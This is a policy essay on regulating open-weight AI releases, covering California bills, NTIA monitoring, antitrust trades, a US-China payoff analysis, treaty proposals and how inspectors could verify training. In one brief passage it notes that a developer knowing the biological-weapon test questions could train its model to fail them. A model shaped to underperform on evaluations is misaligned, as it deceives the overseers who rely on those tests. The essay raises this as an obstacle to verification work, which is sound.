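California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor any derivatives would cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Responsibility for a derivative would have passed to someone else only if that person spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. Removing a model's refusals costs far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible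 for guarding against it.

SB 1047 was more moderate than its opponents sometimes suggested. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The state could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million.

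In his veto message, Newsom said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of the thresholds, but it does not explain the change of approach in SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. SB 53 differs mainly in dropping the duty of care for what derivatives might do.

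Liability does little to deter leakers and people who publish derivatives, since few could pay for the damage from a disaster and many are anonymous. It could still reduce leaks if victims could sue a developer for guarding its weights carelessly. Large incumbents would probably cope best with strict liability because they can afford lawyers and insurance. Closed developers would also have an advantage in court because they could show that they had monitored customers and blocked misuse.

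### Monitoring with triggers

President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, to study open weights. In July 2024 it reported that there was not enough evidence on marginal risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some future ones.

NTIA proposed that officials collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary. FedScoop reported that collecting evidence could include compulsory audits and disclosures for both closed and open models. To evaluate the evidence, officials would measure the open-weight lag and develop benchmarks and definitions to show when action might be appropriate, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Action could include restricting access. The Decoder's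 *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now* adds that NTIA thought an immediate ban would prevent researchers and regulators from learning more about the technology.

This plan had a good reason behind it, since a government that restricts models without evidence may block many beneficial releases. But the report did not set a level of risk at which officials would have to act. NTIA also acknowledged that it offered little insight into future releases.

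The government carried out parts of NTIA's plan. CAISI has tested open models and estimated how far they trail closed ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had commissioned the report, on his first day in office in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security had used NTIA's recommendation to justify exempting open weights from the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials do not appear to have published any trigger. CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but no rule required either government to act on the results.

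Testing an open model after publication can only inform decisions about the next one. A testing requirement would work better if it were triggered by the abilities of closed models, where dangerous capabilities usually appear first. For example, once a closed model can reliably break into a defended network, a rule could require developers to test for that skill before publishing any model's weights. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, so the government would have to write the rule in advance. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its first regulations, which is about as long as the lag.

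Monitoring alone would not restrain a small developer or a leaker, but it could warn defenders about what they might soon release. Monitoring also puts little burden on new companies. Incumbents could still influence which tests the government used, perhaps by promoting those on which rivals' models look dangerous.

A new bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would continue the monitoring, but mostly to promote American models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) says the bill was introduced on 27 August. A House subcommittee approved it five days later. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes the bill's aim as encouraging people to use American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

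*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a summary from Evans' office, says the Commerce Department would identify barriers to the use of American open models and assess models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons, and would be public so customers could use them to choose a model. The summary mentions no power to delay a release. It also mentions no similar assessment of American models, so an American company could publish a model just as capable of helping to make a weapon without the same scrutiny.

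### Antitrust relief in return for releases

Developers could also make some decisions together. The leading companies could follow the advice of Bostrom and colleagues by pooling their test results and agreeing to hold back a dangerous capability. But an agreement to keep weights private might violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the leading companies about whether regulators would let them coordinate on safety, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what they allow. Just Security explains that in-house lawyers may not let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, and that legal reviews are harder for start-ups to afford. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they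 had already made available to the public. Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed giving companies legal protection (a safe harbour) for working together on safety and against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* presents the proposal mainly as a way to compete with China. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models had 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

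Most of the other designs try to prevent harmful releases, while this one also tries to bring about beneficial ones that companies would withhold for commercial reasons. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic might publish an older model that was no longer dangerous but still useful to universities and hospitals. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that suitable models may be hard to find, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the company's valuable techniques.

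The two halves of the trade could also conflict. If a company lost its legal protection whenever a model it had promised by a certain date failed the evaluation, it would have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. If companies kept the protection after a failure, those that preferred secrecy would have a reason to submit unsuitable models. An independent body could reduce these problems by choosing both the evaluator and the model.

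The main sanction would presumably be losing the safe harbour, which matters only to companies that want it. Meta can already publish without joining, and American antitrust relief does not, in practice, extend to Moonshot. The trade would not stop a leaker either, although companies might protect their weights better if they could legally share information about attempted thefts.

Incumbents could exploit antitrust relief. Companies allowed to discuss dangerous capabilities might also discuss prices, or agree that smaller rivals' models were too risky to publish. The schedule might hurt those rivals too, since a large company could give away an older model just as a start-up began selling a similar one. The government could limit these risks by restricting the protection to defined safety subjects and having an official attend the meetings, but smaller companies and customers would also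 need a way to challenge the group's decisions.

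## Could states agree to limit releases?

The United States and China cannot bind each other's developers, such as Meta and Moonshot, through domestic laws or instructions. But if each government stopped its own developers from publishing a dangerous model, together they would cover most of the companies able to train one. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. However, each government might gain by breaking such an agreement.

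### The bargain between two states

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to let their developers publish a new model's weights. A country that publishes alone gains influence, because foreign companies build on its models. If both publish, neither gains much influence and developers in both countries lose sales, so both countries would prefer that neither published. The first column of illustrative payoffs shows this case. In the second column, the first release also does 2 units of harm to each country, for example by helping terrorists, and releasing a second, equally capable model adds no more harm.

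| Outcome | US and Chinese payoffs, no shared harm | US and Chinese payoffs, shared harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US publishes | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only China publishes | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both publish | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without shared harm, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 more by publishing than by withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both withheld.

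The result changes if both governments fear the released capability. With a shared harm of 2, publishing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so neither country wants to go first. But if China publishes anyway, the harm occurs whatever the United States does, and the United States does better by publishing too. Mutual restraint and mutual release are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of the other. With these payoffs, withholding is the better choice if *p* × *h* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that the other country withholds and *h* is the harm to each country. That chance must be more than 50% if the harm is 2, but only more than 10% if the harm is 10.

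A third state makes restraint less useful. If it has a chance *q* of publishing an equal model regardless, the condition becomes *p* × (1 − *q*) × *h* > 1. Even two governments that trust each other completely would then give up on restraint once *q* reached 50% at a harm of 2, or 90% at a harm of 10. France is an obvious candidate for the third state, since Mistral published a trillion-parameter model in October.

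The two countries face the same choice with every generation of models, which makes agreement easier. In the first column, a country that breaks an agreement gains 1 once, but loses 2 in every later round if the other country responds by publishing too. A government that gives each round more than a third of the weight of the one before would therefore keep the agreement. The threat of retaliation works only if the other country notices a breach, and retaliating cannot take back weights that are already public.

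The United States and China appear to fear some of the same capabilities. After their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that small groups could acquire biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and argues that neither country would benefit. A shared limit based on how much a model could help with biological weapons is therefore more plausible than one based on its general ability.

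The payoffs are probably not equal, though. MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that China publishes almost all its models and relies on them to spread its technology abroad. If publishing alone were worth 6 to China instead of 4, it would still be worth 4 after a harm of 2, and China would prefer it to restraint. The United States could make restraint preferable again with a concession worth more than 1, such as better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this trade because they expect Beijing to see any pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

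An American president might also be unable to keep a promise to limit releases, because no federal law clearly allows the government to stop Meta from publishing model weights.

### Keeping dangerous weights from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its case for cooperation on rival states' shared fear of terrorists. These states already cooperate to keep materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and the paper proposes extending this to advanced chips and the weights of models with catastrophic capabilities. It treats publishing such weights as irreversible proliferation. Weaker models could stay open, so Alexandr Wang, one of the paper's authors, may not have contradicted himself by later leading AI work at Meta, which published Muse Spark's weights.

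Under this plan, each state does most of the checking at home. Officials license chip exports and track the chips to their data centres, and manufacturers build in functions that can disable chips in unauthorised places. Developers guard their weights against spies and dishonest employees. The plan isn't a treaty, so it has no inspectors to judge a release and no agreed penalty for one.

The threat it does include is meant for a rival that seemed close to gaining an overwhelming lead in AI. A state could sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. This might stop the rival from training a model, but it is of little use once the weights are public.

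### Stopping the training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, wants to prevent dangerous models from being built, because its researchers fear that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

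Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 processors would have to keep it in a declared facility, where a new international body could monitor its use. National intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find undeclared sites. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

This would limit releases very effectively, because developers would have no new frontier weights to publish or leak. Kimi K3 and other published models would remain in circulation but become harder to use in secret. K3 needs at least 18 H100s, enough to bring a private cluster under the monitoring rules. Small modifications would fall below the limits on training. The run that roughly doubled a Qwen model's mathematics score took about 10^19 calculations, a ten-thousandth of the amount the draft allows for further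 training.

A government that worries only about open weights would have to give up a great deal under the draft. The agreement would also stop companies from training new closed models, and its computing limit is low enough to cover research models. Apertus's 70-billion-parameter model took about six times the permitted computing, as estimated by the usual rule of thumb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

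### Shared limits on particular capabilities

Narrower proposals would rule out only a few dangerous capabilities or uses of AI. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists from China and the West proposed several such "red lines" in Beijing, including AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction and AI that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of government, asks states to agree on limits of this kind by the end of 2026. It leaves most of the details, including inspections and penalties, to the states.

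A workable rule for open weights might forbid publishing a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon once it has been fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. Each government's testing institute would test models from its own country and share the results with the other government. If developers had to give notice before publishing, the institutes would usually have time for these tests, since the American and British institutes assessed the cyber skills of Moonshot's K3 before the company published its weights.

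Sharing the tests is harder. Detailed questions about biological weapons are dangerous, and a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them. The two institutes might therefore exchange only scores and a description of their methods, which would require more trust. Many other governments could not check the scores. The UN panel's preliminary report found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard.

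If one state breaches the agreement, the natural penalty is that the other is no longer bound by it. This is a poor penalty where biological capabilities are concerned, because a state that retaliated by publishing a second dangerous model would mostly hurt itself. Trade sanctions would be a more credible penalty.

### What inspectors could see

Large training runs are hard to hide. The table shows how many H100s would reach three legal or proposed thresholds in 100 days if they ran at 40% of their rated speed. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

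| Calculations | Where the threshold appears | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | The draft by Scher and colleagues | About 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A site drawing 40 megawatts uses as much electricity as roughly 30,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its transformers and cooling equipment. But 290 processors would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre. To enforce a low threshold, inspectors would need records of who owns the chips and the right to enter buildings. The threshold would also have to fall as developers learned to do more with the same computing power.

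Even inside a large data centre, inspectors have to tell training apart from ordinary work for customers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a log of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would then collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the logged training to check that the results matched. A fingerprint that matched nothing in the log would point to a hidden run. The method depends on chips that owners cannot tamper with and on knowing where most chips are, and no treaty has yet used it.

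Copying a finished model requires none of this equipment. K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on a single drive, and a 10-gigabit connection, common in data centres, could transfer them in about 19 minutes. A government could pass the weights to an ally or a spy agency, and inspectors counting chips would see nothing unusual.

An open release is much easier to notice, because its publisher wants people to download the files, but other governments may not know who uploaded them. A state could publish a model through an anonymous account and claim it was stolen. If inspectors had recorded fingerprints during training, they could match the files to the data centre that produced them, but not to the uploader. An agreement could instead hold each state responsible for any weights that leak from its territory, whatever the cause. This would also give governments a reason to prevent real thefts.

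States in an agreement could therefore check large training runs, tests before a declared release, and the origin of many published weights. They couldn't check whether a state had kept or shared secret copies, or whether someone was modifying a model on a few processors.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than inspectors of model weights would, because nobody can copy plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A country that gives some away has less left, so inspectors can look for missing plutonium by comparing the country's stocks with its records. Software can be given away without reducing the owner's supply. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad despite US export controls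 on such software. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996, while people around the world kept using their copies. AI developers need scarce equipment to train a frontier model, as states do to produce plutonium, but the finished weights can be copied and spread as PGP was.

### Where the talks stand

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times without agreeing to limit any release. At their first formal meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the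 only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks, and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

Neither president made his nuclear promise conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a model for future understandings, and such promises need no inspectors. But they work only if each side would hold back anyway, and both countries currently encourage their developers to publish weights.

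In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions open weights. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, with the next due by the end of November.

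The incident channel could still help if a model leaked, because an early warning would give defenders in the other country time to prepare. The governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger, an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He notes that both governments would also need to make their own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under either approach, the channel might not cover a company's deliberate release of a dangerous model until somebody used the model in an attack.

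On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Any shared limit on releases would require comparable tests, but he did not propose requiring models to pass them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US chip rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention open weights. The next day, in an interview described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent announced an agreement that people should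 always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said that the two countries could create safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins".

Some American analysts want the dialogue to go further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has written that it should aim for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much to expect of the talks at this stage. They would let technical experts discuss how to make open models safer, but keep restrictions off the agenda until the two governments trust each other more. This may be the only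 way to keep China in the talks, but it postpones any limit on releases while open models continue to improve.

Wider international texts discuss openness more. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain, backed a declaration that endorsed open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues note that it does not address the particular problems of advanced models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, published its preliminary report in July. Tse and colleagues cite the report in arguing that developers can no longer track how people use a model once its weights are public, and that shared risk thresholds are urgently needed. They found that nobody had yet set out international thresholds specifically for open-weight models. The panel plans a fuller report in 2027, but it can only advise governments,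 not bind them.
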